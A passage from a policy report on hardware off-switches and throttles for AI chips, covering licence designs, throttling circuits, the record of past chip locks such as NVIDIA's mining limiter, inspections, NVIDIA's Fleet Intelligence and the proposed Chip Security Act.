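A year later, Petrie (2025) considered firmware too easy for a skilled attacker to defeat, because breaking one of a few components, such as the record of used licences or the mechanism that halts the chip, could be enough. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the licence check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does a simple but necessary part of the chip's normal work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits next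 to them.

Every block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number that it uses only once. The chip collects the nonces and sends them, probably through the owner, to whoever authorises its use. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, and the block that generated the nonce checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. The public key is part of the block's wiring, so the chip contains no secret that an attacker could extract.

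Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which acts when a signal stops arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place. An owner could block the command by disconnecting the chip from the internet or shielding it from radio signals. With a dead man's switch, disconnecting the chip stops its licence renewals, which causes the switch to act.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Issuing the licences could be the larger burden. If 100,000 chips had 1,000 blocks each and every block needed its own daily licence, the authoriser would have to produce 100 million signatures a day, or about 1,160 a second. Hourly licences would raise that to nearly 28,000 a second.

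The blocks would make a poor throttle because halting some of them makes the chip produce faulty results rather than run more slowly. The missing additions or misdirected data spoil the calculation. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular model weights or approved workloads. This would let the authoriser control which work the chip does, but not how fast it runs.

Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case one has an unexpected weakness. One kind uses no cryptography and instead stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each licence has to reveal 50 of them. Because each renewal exposes some of the bits, he would renew these blocks monthly. If renewals ended, a chip that combined them with blocks renewed daily would normally stop within a day. If someone broke the cryptography, the monthly blocks would still stop the chip, but perhaps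 weeks later.

### A processor that supervises the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a more adaptable design. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state. Its firmware could enforce rules on what the chip does.

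These chips are appealing because their rules could be changed after they leave the factory. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass a chip's check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The rules might restrict the type and size of a computation, or require a licence.

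A flexHEG could in principle enforce a speed limit by having its guarantee processor delay the data that passes through it. This would slow a training run, because the chips constantly exchange results. It would hardly slow a small model answering questions on one chip, since the chip reads the model's weights from memory inside the enclosure. Because the guarantee processor sits outside the AI chip, it would also need control over the chip's own clock or memory to slow that work.

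FlexHEGs are a family of designs. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cover hardware built into the accelerator, hardware added afterwards, and changes to firmware and software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI computing, calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends working on offline licences alongside them.

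*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares flexHEGs with the embedded blocks. A single enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed circuits, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much speed a chip would lose by routing all its traffic through another processor.

### Licences that need several signatures

Any of these chips could require more than one signature on a licence. Petrie suggested this in a 2024 design as protection against a stolen key. If a licence needs signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, a thief with one regulator's key can't issue one. Ansari describes a flexHEG version in which all or most of an agreed group of governments would have to approve an operating licence.

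The number of signatures also determines how many signers it takes to stop the chips. If a renewal needs k signatures from n possible signers, then n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it. With three signers, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Signers who can keep the chips running | Signers who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one | All three together |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two |
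| 3 of 3 | All three together | Any one |

A unanimous rule makes it easy to stop the chips in an emergency, but it also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each signer independently missed 1% of renewals, a three-of-three rule would fail about 3% of the time. With daily renewals, that is about 11 failures a year, compared with about one every nine years under a two-of-three rule.

Ansari also discusses allowing a large training run to start only after every required party has signed for it. He rates this idea as speculative because no prototype exists, and designers haven't settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a signer doesn't respond. If the chip treats a missing response as approval, its owner could get a run approved by blocking a signer's messages. If the chip treats it as refusal, anyone who can disrupt the signer's network can stop the chips.

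### From stopping to slowing

Some proposals include a throttle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter and a "throttling action", which is what the chip does when it has no valid licence. The chip could shut down, continue at reduced capacity, or lose only one ability, such as fast transfers to memory.

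Ansari reports that a 2024 design from RAND, an American research organisation, would drop an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. A model that normally generates 80 tokens a second for one user would generate less than one, if the limit applied equally to memory. Firmware couldn't slow an A100 that much by lowering the core clock alone, because the chip's lowest setting is 15% of its top clock. It would have to pause the chip most of the time or switch off most of its cores.

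Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked with two Princeton colleagues on circuits that would slow a chip by degrees. They simulated an A100 and restricted its L2 cache, the store between the cores and the main memory, and its shared memory, a small working store inside each group of cores. They cut each resource in steps to an eighth of its normal level or, for delay, raised it to eight times normal. The deepest cuts had these effects on the matrix multiplications they tested:

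| What the circuit restricts | Prefill slows by | Decode slows by |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Rate at which the L2 cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Delay before the L2 cache responds | 3% | 80% |
| Access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

The delay circuit would slow decode sharply, which a core clock limit can't do. Any extra wait for data adds to decode's time per token, whereas prefill can keep calculating while it waits. An authority worried about an AI agent could therefore slow the agent's output and leave prefill, and probably training, almost unaffected.

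Each circuit would add at most about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells), which is negligible on a modern GPU. Changing the level takes one clock cycle, and prefill settled at its new speed after 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. The paper's figure is about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error, but either delay is far shorter than the time people take to decide.

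These results come from a simulator, so a real chip could respond differently. Ma and Forzani do not specify who would give the order or on what evidence. They assume that no software can reach the circuits and that an outside command would need a valid cryptographic signature. An expired licence could trigger the same circuits, so a licensing scheme could slow chips instead of stopping them.

### Three routes to a partial limit

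Even a licence that only allows or forbids computing could be used to set a partial limit. The proposals include the components for the first two routes in this table, but using them as a throttle is an inference.

| Route | What the proposals contain | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| License only some chips | Petrie's 2024 licences are each valid for one chip | Number of working chips |
| Ration metered work | Petrie meters clock cycles; O'Gara and colleagues list other possible meters | Total work over a period |
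| Sign a maximum clock | No such field in Petrie's example licence; this would be an addition | Speed of each chip |

Licensing half of a fleet halves its capacity but doesn't slow the chips that still run. A training run spread over the whole fleet would have to restart on half as many chips and would take about twice as long. An AI agent needs only a few chips, so the operator could move it to licensed ones without slowing it. In the 2025 design, the nonce is a random number, so unless the request also identified the chip, the authoriser could limit how many licences it signed but not which chips received them.

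A regulator could use the meter to ration computation. The example licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts an A100 8.2 days, so issuing one every 16.4 days would halve the chip's average output. The chip would still run at full speed for 8.2 days, then stop for the next 8.2. Smaller licences would spread the work more evenly, and issuing ten minutes' worth of cycles every 20 minutes would come close to running the chip at half speed. Large rations suit a limit on the total computation in a training run, but they would not slow an attack that takes a few hours.

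The choice of meter determines which workloads use up their allowance first. O'Gara and colleagues list arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to and from memory, and traffic between chips as quantities to meter. Metering memory traffic would restrict decode most. When serving a single user, Llama2-7B has to read 12.56 gibibytes of weights for every token it generates. A hypothetical allowance of one petabyte would last about 74,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes at 80 tokens a second. Batching requests would yield many more tokens from the same allowance.

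The most direct throttle would be a signed maximum clock speed. The regulator would include it in the licence, and the firmware would keep the clock at or below it. An operator could still use the driver to set a lower speed, but not to exceed the maximum. The firmware could also drop the clock to a low default, such as 210 megahertz, when the licence expired.

Because a core clock limit may barely slow decode, the licence could also set the memory clock. On Hopper chips, changing the memory clock might require interrupting running jobs.

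### How quickly an expiring licence works

A regulator who wanted to stop these chips would simply stop renewing their licences. Each chip would continue until its current licence ran out. Suppose every licence lasts a time L, chips renew only at the end, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the fleet. At time t after renewals stop, the share of chips still running is

share running = 1 − t/L

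until t reaches L, when the last chip stops.

| Licence length | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 1 day | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 77% |
| 7 days | 99% | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| 1 day | 96% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The imaginary operator with 100,000 GPUs could throttle its whole fleet through the BMCs in about 17 minutes. A licence scheme would match that speed only if licences lasted about 17 minutes.

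The fleet-wide share also overstates how quickly the scheme would work against an uncooperative operator. The operator knows when each licence expires and can move its most important job to the chips with the longest left to run. A job that needs a share s of the fleet can continue for (1 − s) · L, where L is the length of a licence. With 30-day licences, a job on a tenth of the chips could run for another 27 days, and a copy of a model that fits on eight GPUs could run for almost the full 30. The regulator should therefore plan for the full licence period rather than the average time left.

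A training run with no spare chips would be disrupted sooner. If its 1,024 GPUs had 30-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, a GPU would stop about every 42 minutes. Each time, the other GPUs would have to wait while the operator reorganised the run to continue without it.

Throttling through licences takes just as long, because if the regulator began issuing licences with a lower maximum clock, an owner would have no reason to load one until the old, faster licence ran out.

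Several details could lengthen the delay:

- Petrie's firmware can store more than one licence to avoid interruptions. An owner who had saved 12 monthly licences could run for a year. Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation, a statement signed by the chip, that it has used its old licences before they issue more.
- A licence measured in cycles has no fixed expiry date. At 52 megahertz, the clock of one idle GPU in a user's readout, 10¹⁵ cycles would last 222 days. An owner could keep some chips idle and use them later.
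- A licence could expire on a set date instead, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

Shorter licences can stop chips sooner but make them more dependent on the licence server. A chip can't distinguish a failed server from one that has refused a renewal. If the server went down for six hours, less than 1% of a fleet with 30-day licences would stop, compared with 25% of a fleet with daily licences and all of a fleet with hourly ones. In the 2025 design, a chip also loses its allowance whenever it powers off, so a power cut during a server outage would leave it unable to restart. Petrie recommends licences that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

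Renewing early protects against outages, but it delays an intended stop by the same amount. If chips replaced their daily licences after 12 hours, the fleet could keep running through a 12-hour outage. A regulator who stopped renewals would also have to wait 12 hours before the first chip stopped.

Throttling chips at expiry would ease this trade-off. Suppose a chip ran at half its normal clock for the first day after its licence expired, before stopping. An outage of less than a day would then slow customers' chips without stopping them, so the regulator could risk shorter licences. It could also combine licences with the kind of signed command that Ma and Forzani assume. Chips that received the command would slow at once, and those whose owners had blocked it would slow and then stop after their licences expired.

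### Installed chips and new ones

Only firmware licensing has a plausible route onto large numbers of chips already in data centres.

| Design | Could it run on installed chips? | Stated lead time | Stated hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware licence | Yes, if they have the necessary security features | Prototype in 3 months, stronger version in 6, deployment within 12 | None |
| CNAS's hardened module | No, though firmware could provide an early version | 18 months to 4 years | An extra module on each chip |
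| Petrie's security blocks | No | Years | About 0.5% of the chip's area for 10,000 blocks |
| FlexHEG | Perhaps, with hardware added later | Several years for strong physical security | Enclosure and second processor; loss of speed unknown |
| Ma and Forzani's throttles | No | A new chip design | About 10,000 flip-flops or fewer for each throttle |

Petrie's one-year estimate dates from 2024 and depends on the chip maker, because only the maker can sign the update. NVIDIA's documents for the H100 list secure boot and rollback protection, which prevents an owner from returning to older firmware, but not how much secure memory is free for recording licences. Petrie thought the update would be simpler than NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware wouldn't have to detect what kind of work the chip was doing.

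Owners would also have to install the firmware update. Few would volunteer to let someone else stop their chips, so Petrie suggests making installation a legal duty, a condition of the warranty or a requirement for easier export approval. The regulator could then use attestation to check which chips had the new firmware. CNAS sees early firmware licences mainly as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely.

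Designs that need new silicon would take much longer to have an effect. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and about 4 more years for wide deployment. On that timeline, a project begun in October 2026 would finish development between April 2028 and October 2030, and the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

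The unlicensed share could shrink faster than that suggests, because companies are buying chips so quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip required a licence, unlicensed chips would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 4% after four years. But companies could still run everything on the old chips that they could run before the change, for as long as the hardware lasted.

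O'Gara and colleagues therefore highly value anything that works on existing chips. To get the new chips built, CNAS recommended in a December 2024 working paper that the US government fund the research and promise chip makers that exports of chips with approved security features wouldn't face new restrictions.

Chip buyers would face problems that the transistor counts don't reflect. A sealed enclosure makes it harder to cool a chip that draws hundreds of watts, and prevents the operator's staff from repairing it. A faulty lock can also stop a chip whose owner has a valid licence. If each chip had one false stop every 1,000 days (an invented rate), a cluster of 10,000 chips would have ten a day, and each could interrupt a training run that used the whole cluster.

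## How well chip-level restrictions have held against owners

A usage licence restrains a chip's owner only if the owner can't remove the licence check. Owners haven't had the chance to try this on the proposed licence chips, which are still at the research stage, but companies have sold other hardware with similar locks. NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and miners fully defeated the limit on some of them after about 14 months. NVIDIA also still slows virtual GPUs that have no licence. Intel charged customers to switch on features already built into their processors, and apparently gave up after three years because buyers objected.

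### The mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for NVIDIA's graphics cards. Miners' earnings depend on their hash rate, which is how many guesses per second their hardware makes at a mathematical puzzle. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut its hash rate by about 50%. NVIDIA launched a separate line of processors for professional miners at the same time.

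NVIDIA controlled the driver, chip and firmware that enforced the GeForce RTX 3060's limit on crypto mining. Its spokesman claimed that a "secure handshake" between the three prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By mid-March, NVIDIA had accidentally published a driver containing code meant only for internal use, which lifted the card's Ethereum mining limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported. A later driver restored the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

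NVIDIA then extended the limiter to three more models, starting with cards shipped in late May. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full hash rate, so miners who owned them had no limiter to bypass.

Outsiders took longer to break Nvidia's mining limiter. One group's mining software reached about 70% of full speed. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash claimed to have fully unlocked some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that independent testers confirmed this on one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million. Some owners of other models saw no improvement.

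NVIDIA put a revised limiter on two cards released in 2022, but it lasted only a few months. Soon after the May unlock, NiceHash claimed to reach 90% of full speed on those cards too, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

Ethereum stopped using GPUs on 15 September 2022, and NVIDIA released a driver without the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 75 million to over 103 million hashes per second when mining a currency similar to Ethereum. The limiter was therefore still slowing some mining software when NVIDIA removed it, even though miners could download a program that bypassed it.

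A licence check would be simpler than the limiter because it wouldn't have to detect one kind of calculation among many, but it would be just as vulnerable to a vendor's mistake. If NVIDIA accidentally signed firmware that skipped the check, every chip of that model could accept it as genuine. Rollback protection would block that firmware only on chips whose owners had already installed a newer version.

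### Licences for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. Each virtual machine needs a licence, and one that can't get a licence slows down in stages. The timings below come from NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general-purpose computing on GPUs, including AI.

| Time since the machine started | Graphics | CUDA programs |
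|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames a second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames a second | Stop working |

NVIDIA's GPU licensing scheme is a commercial example of a restriction that slows a GPU down before stopping it when a licence is missing. The *GRID Licensing User Guide*, which covers the Tesla M6 and M60, describes an older version that had no grace period and limited unlicensed GPUs to three frames a second from the start.

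NVIDIA issues the licences through an online portal. A licence server, which the customer can run, then lends them to virtual machines over the network. The customer can therefore handle daily distribution, but can't create more licences than it has bought.

NVIDIA enforces some licence requirements through software and others only by contract. Where the requirement is only contractual, the software never checks for a licence, and `nvidia-smi` lists the product as licensed even when no licence is in use, so an inspector couldn't rely on its output as evidence. For one product, the software enforces a licence for a single user, and the contract covers anyone else using it at the same time.

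NVIDIA offered virtualisation only on certain professional and data-centre GPUs and used software to block it on gaming cards that were also capable of it. Subramaniam (12 April 2021) reported in *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* that a group of enthusiasts had broken this lock. The lock controlled which cards could use virtualisation, so breaking it doesn't show that anyone defeated the slowdown for unlicensed machines.

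NVIDIA's documentation still includes the licensing guide in 2026, so the scheme remains in place. It may have lasted as much because of who the customers are as because of the technology. A business that depends on NVIDIA for updates and support has good reason to pay, and one caught without licences would have broken its contract. The risk of losing support or breaking a contract wouldn't deter a government that has decided to defy an export ban.

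### Intel On Demand

Intel introduced On Demand in November 2022 for two generations of its Xeon server processors (Parisi, 2022, *New Chip Licensing Model Introduced with 'Intel On Demand'*). These chips contained extra circuits for tasks such as moving data and distributing network traffic, and on some models the circuits stayed off until the customer paid. Customers could buy permanent activation or pay for what they used.

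Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how a customer received a code by email, entered it on Lenovo's website with the processor's ID and the server's serial number, and downloaded an activation key that worked only on that processor. Petrie's proposed licences are also tied to a single chip.

According to TechSpot, Intel archived the public software for its pay-to-unlock chip project on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. It made no formal announcement. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that Intel's next generation of server chips also lacks the feature. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers criticized the scheme because they felt they were paying twice for circuits already inside their processors. The article does not mention anyone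 breaking the lock technically. A similar Intel scheme for consumer processors about 15 years earlier was also unpopular.

Intel On Demand was a weak test of security because owners had little reason to attack it. The processors worked normally without the extra features, and customers who disliked the terms could buy something else. Owners would have a much stronger motive to break a lock that stopped the whole chip. Intel's experience is better evidence about sales, since it suggests that a chip maker that voluntarily adds an unpopular lock may drop it before anyone breaks it. A legal requirement covering every chip maker would remove the option of dropping the lock.

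### Tenants, owners and state laboratories

CNAS distinguishes three settings in which a restriction might have to work, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and don't care if they are discovered.

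The attacker's access to the hardware matters as well as their budget. The table roughly matches each kind of attacker to the protection it would require.

| Attacker | Access | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant renting a server | Software only | Sound firmware, quick security fixes and no access to the BMC |
| Owner who fears being caught | The chip itself | Seals or other features that reveal tampering, plus inspections |
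| State laboratory, or an owner with its help | The chip, specialist equipment and plenty of time | A chip that nobody can alter and still use |

Tenants are the easiest to restrain because they have no physical access to the chip, and an operator's out-of-band power cap already applies to them. To escape a firmware limit, a tenant would need a flaw it could exploit through software, and the operator could take the server back after noticing the exploit.

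An owner can open the server, so inspectors need to be able to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has interfered with it. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising and fairly feasible next step that may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

A device would have to be tamper-proof to hold against a state laboratory, since showing evidence of tampering wouldn't be enough. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the budget to tamper with it, so a chip could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a government. A tamper-resistant device is one that some attackers can afford to break and others can't.

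Commercial chip security generally aims to protect the owner's secrets from outsiders, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to retest existing components, such as secure memory and counters, with the owner as the attacker. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, and adapting it to AI chips may take substantial work.

A sealed case around the chip could respond to tampering by erasing a key that the chip needs to start, as some commercial security devices already do. But the case's sensors need electricity, so protecting a chip in a shipping crate would require a battery in the case. Designers could instead derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the case, so that damaging it would make the key unrecoverable even with the power off. Nobody has yet tested such protections extensively on high-performance AI chips,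 and O'Gara and colleagues expect such testing to be difficult without the chip makers' help.

As circuits shrink and chips gain layers, it becomes harder for an owner to find the part of a chip that enforces a rule, but also harder for a defender to find a hidden alteration. The laboratory equipment for examining and modifying chips is also getting cheaper.

O'Gara and colleagues took their three-part licensing system from 2024 work by RAND researchers. They point out that even with a secure licence, the owner gets more computing than the licence allows if the meter undercounts work or the throttling fails. They suggest metering several quantities at once, so that a false reading of one would be inconsistent with the others. They also call for more research on whether owners could bypass throttling on current chips.

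In 2025, academic researchers showed that attackers with physical access to current server hardware could undermine attestation, which a regulator might hope to use to check chip-level restrictions remotely.

CNAS recommends that the US government first allow exports of chips with a given set of security features to less risky places, then to riskier ones as the features survive testing. CNAS also recommends that the government pay outsiders to look for flaws, beginning with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the AI chips already on sale.

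### One chip at a time, or every chip at once

Defeating the lock on a single chip may not achieve much. O'Gara and colleagues note that companies typically train the most advanced models on large numbers of chips, sometimes over 100,000 H100s. If a technician had to alter each chip by hand and needed four hours per chip (an invented figure), 100,000 chips would take 400,000 hours, about a year's work for 200 people. Any chips ruined in the process would add to the cost.

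The time needed to alter each chip protects against an unauthorised training run much better than against a dangerous AI agent. At four hours per chip, a technician could alter an eight-GPU server in 32 hours, and one such server is enough to run a copy of a large model.

People can also physically modify hardware on a large scale when the profit justifies it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards had no tamper-proof case, but the reports show that hardware modification isn't confined to laboratories.

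A flaw in firmware removes the need for this work. One team has to find it, and every owner of the same model can then use the result at almost no extra cost. The mining limiter failed in this way both times. NVIDIA's accidental driver and NiceHash's program were downloads, and neither required miners to open their cards. Chips of one design can share flaws in their silicon as well. The total cost of a breach can be written as

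total cost = R + N · c

where R is the cost of finding a method, N the number of chips and c the cost of applying it to each. Physical protection keeps c high. For a firmware flaw, c is close to zero, so everything depends on making R as large as possible.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting N by varying the chip design. If a fleet of 100,000 chips were split equally among five designs, one flaw would free 20,000 of them. That limit might prevent the largest training runs, but the freed chips would still be enough for 2,500 eight-GPU servers. Petrie's plan applies similar reasoning within a single chip by mixing several kinds of security block.

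Replacing chips regularly also helps restrictions hold, because each new generation can fix the flaws of the last. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in use for about three years. If a lock failed 14 months after a chip went on sale, as the mining limiter did, the first buyers could use the chip without restriction for the remaining 22 months. A security update could shorten that period, and the CNAS module would block a chip from running without the latest update. But an owner who had already bypassed the module could ignore the update.

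Having to alter many chips is an obstacle to owners only while the firmware has no flaw they can exploit. A lock spread through the silicon, such as Petrie's, would reduce the dependence on firmware, but fixing a mistake in the lock would mean replacing the chips.

### Gaming cards and data centres

Graphics cards in private homes are among the hardest chips to inspect. NVIDIA didn't know who owned most of its gaming cards, and miners could discuss their successes in public with little fear. Large AI data centres, by contrast, are few, expensive and hard to hide. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so a register of their owners is more realistic than one for gaming cards. CNAS considers a way to track ownership necessary, along with inspections where the risk requires them.

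Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips shows signs of tampering and the inspectors pick n at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an owner has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, checking 300 would expose the tampering about 95% of the time. If it has altered only eight, the same check would find one about 2% of the time. These figures assume that inspectors can choose from all the chips and recognise tampering. Inspections, like the cost of physical alteration, are therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than a small secret deployment.

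A firmware attack might leave no physical trace. Inspectors would then have to examine the firmware with equipment they trusted, because the chip's own report could be false.

In other respects, the mining limiter's history may understate the risk that owners will defeat limits on AI chips. Miners wanted to earn somewhat more from each card. An AI company that escaped a limit might gain a lead over its competitors, and a government might gain a military advantage, so both could justify spending far more on an attack. They could also keep a successful method secret, whereas NiceHash announced its unlock to attract customers, and NVIDIA thereby learned that the limiter had failed.

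Inspections work only at sites that inspectors know about and can enter. Smugglers would keep their chips off any register. A government that refused inspections would raise suspicion, but the refusal would not stop its chips from running.

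## Vendors, governments and the dispute over remote control of chips

Today, a data-centre operator's staff can slow a GPU remotely through the BMC, and anyone with root access to the server can do so through the driver. No publicly documented command lets NVIDIA or any government slow a chip that NVIDIA has already sold.

NVIDIA signs the firmware, so it could write a stricter limit into a new version, but the operator would have to install it. It could also stop renewing a customer's licences for virtual GPU software, which would slow only the machines that run that software. Otherwise, NVIDIA or a government would have to persuade or order the operator to act.

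### What Fleet Intelligence reports

NVIDIA's closest link to its customers' chips is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that it introduced in 2025. The customer installs a small open-source program on its servers, and the program sends measurements from the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program only reads data, so it can't change a power cap or a clock limit.

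*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists three purposes for NVIDIA's service: viewing a company's GPUs around the world, monitoring their health and checking their integrity with cryptography. The service works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but TecnoAndroid mentions cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones. Reports from an H100, a Hopper chip, may therefore be easier to fake.

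Fleet Intelligence can also estimate where a chip is. An NVIDIA official told reporters in 2025 that the software would use communication delays with NVIDIA's own servers, as TRT World reported. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a reply takes time t, then

distance ≤ c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have delayed it. The chip also has to sign its reply with a key that nobody can copy, or else a computer in Malaysia could answer on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen.

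NVIDIA says the service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as are in one of the largest training clusters. For comparison, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The rule covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. For US Commerce Department audits, they will have to verify which chips they have and where those chips are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

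In the announcement, NVIDIA did not say when the requirement would take effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for ignoring it. A provider that wanted to hide a chip could remove the agent or disconnect the server. The missing reports might then prompt an inspection or lead to the loss of the provider's next order.

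None of this slows a GPU, even one that turns up in the wrong country or has stopped reporting.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering whether to require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced that the committee had approved the measure. The vote on the amended text was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*.

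The committee's version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic inspections of the site where the chips are supposed to be. Commerce would decide which methods count. Companies might also have to report any sign of tampering and any chips whose location they couldn't confirm.

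In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects to the deadlines in the committee's text. Commerce would have a year after enactment to impose the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030. Rehman also points out that owners can prepare for inspections held on a regular schedule. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by also arriving at random or at short notice.

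On its own, the definition might be broad enough to include a firmware speed limit. But according to CAIS Action Fund, another clause bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A throttle hinders a chip's capability, so the bill wouldn't require one.

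CAIS Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms, but the clause it quotes only prevents Commerce from relying on the Act to demand a kill switch. A chip maker could still add one voluntarily, and another law could still require it.

By early December 2026, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised wording from the bill and three others on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee also backed the idea on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*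 (2026).

The Act was not yet law on that date. The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That guess covers the whole group of bills, and the final text could still change the clause on kill switches.

### Legal powers over companies

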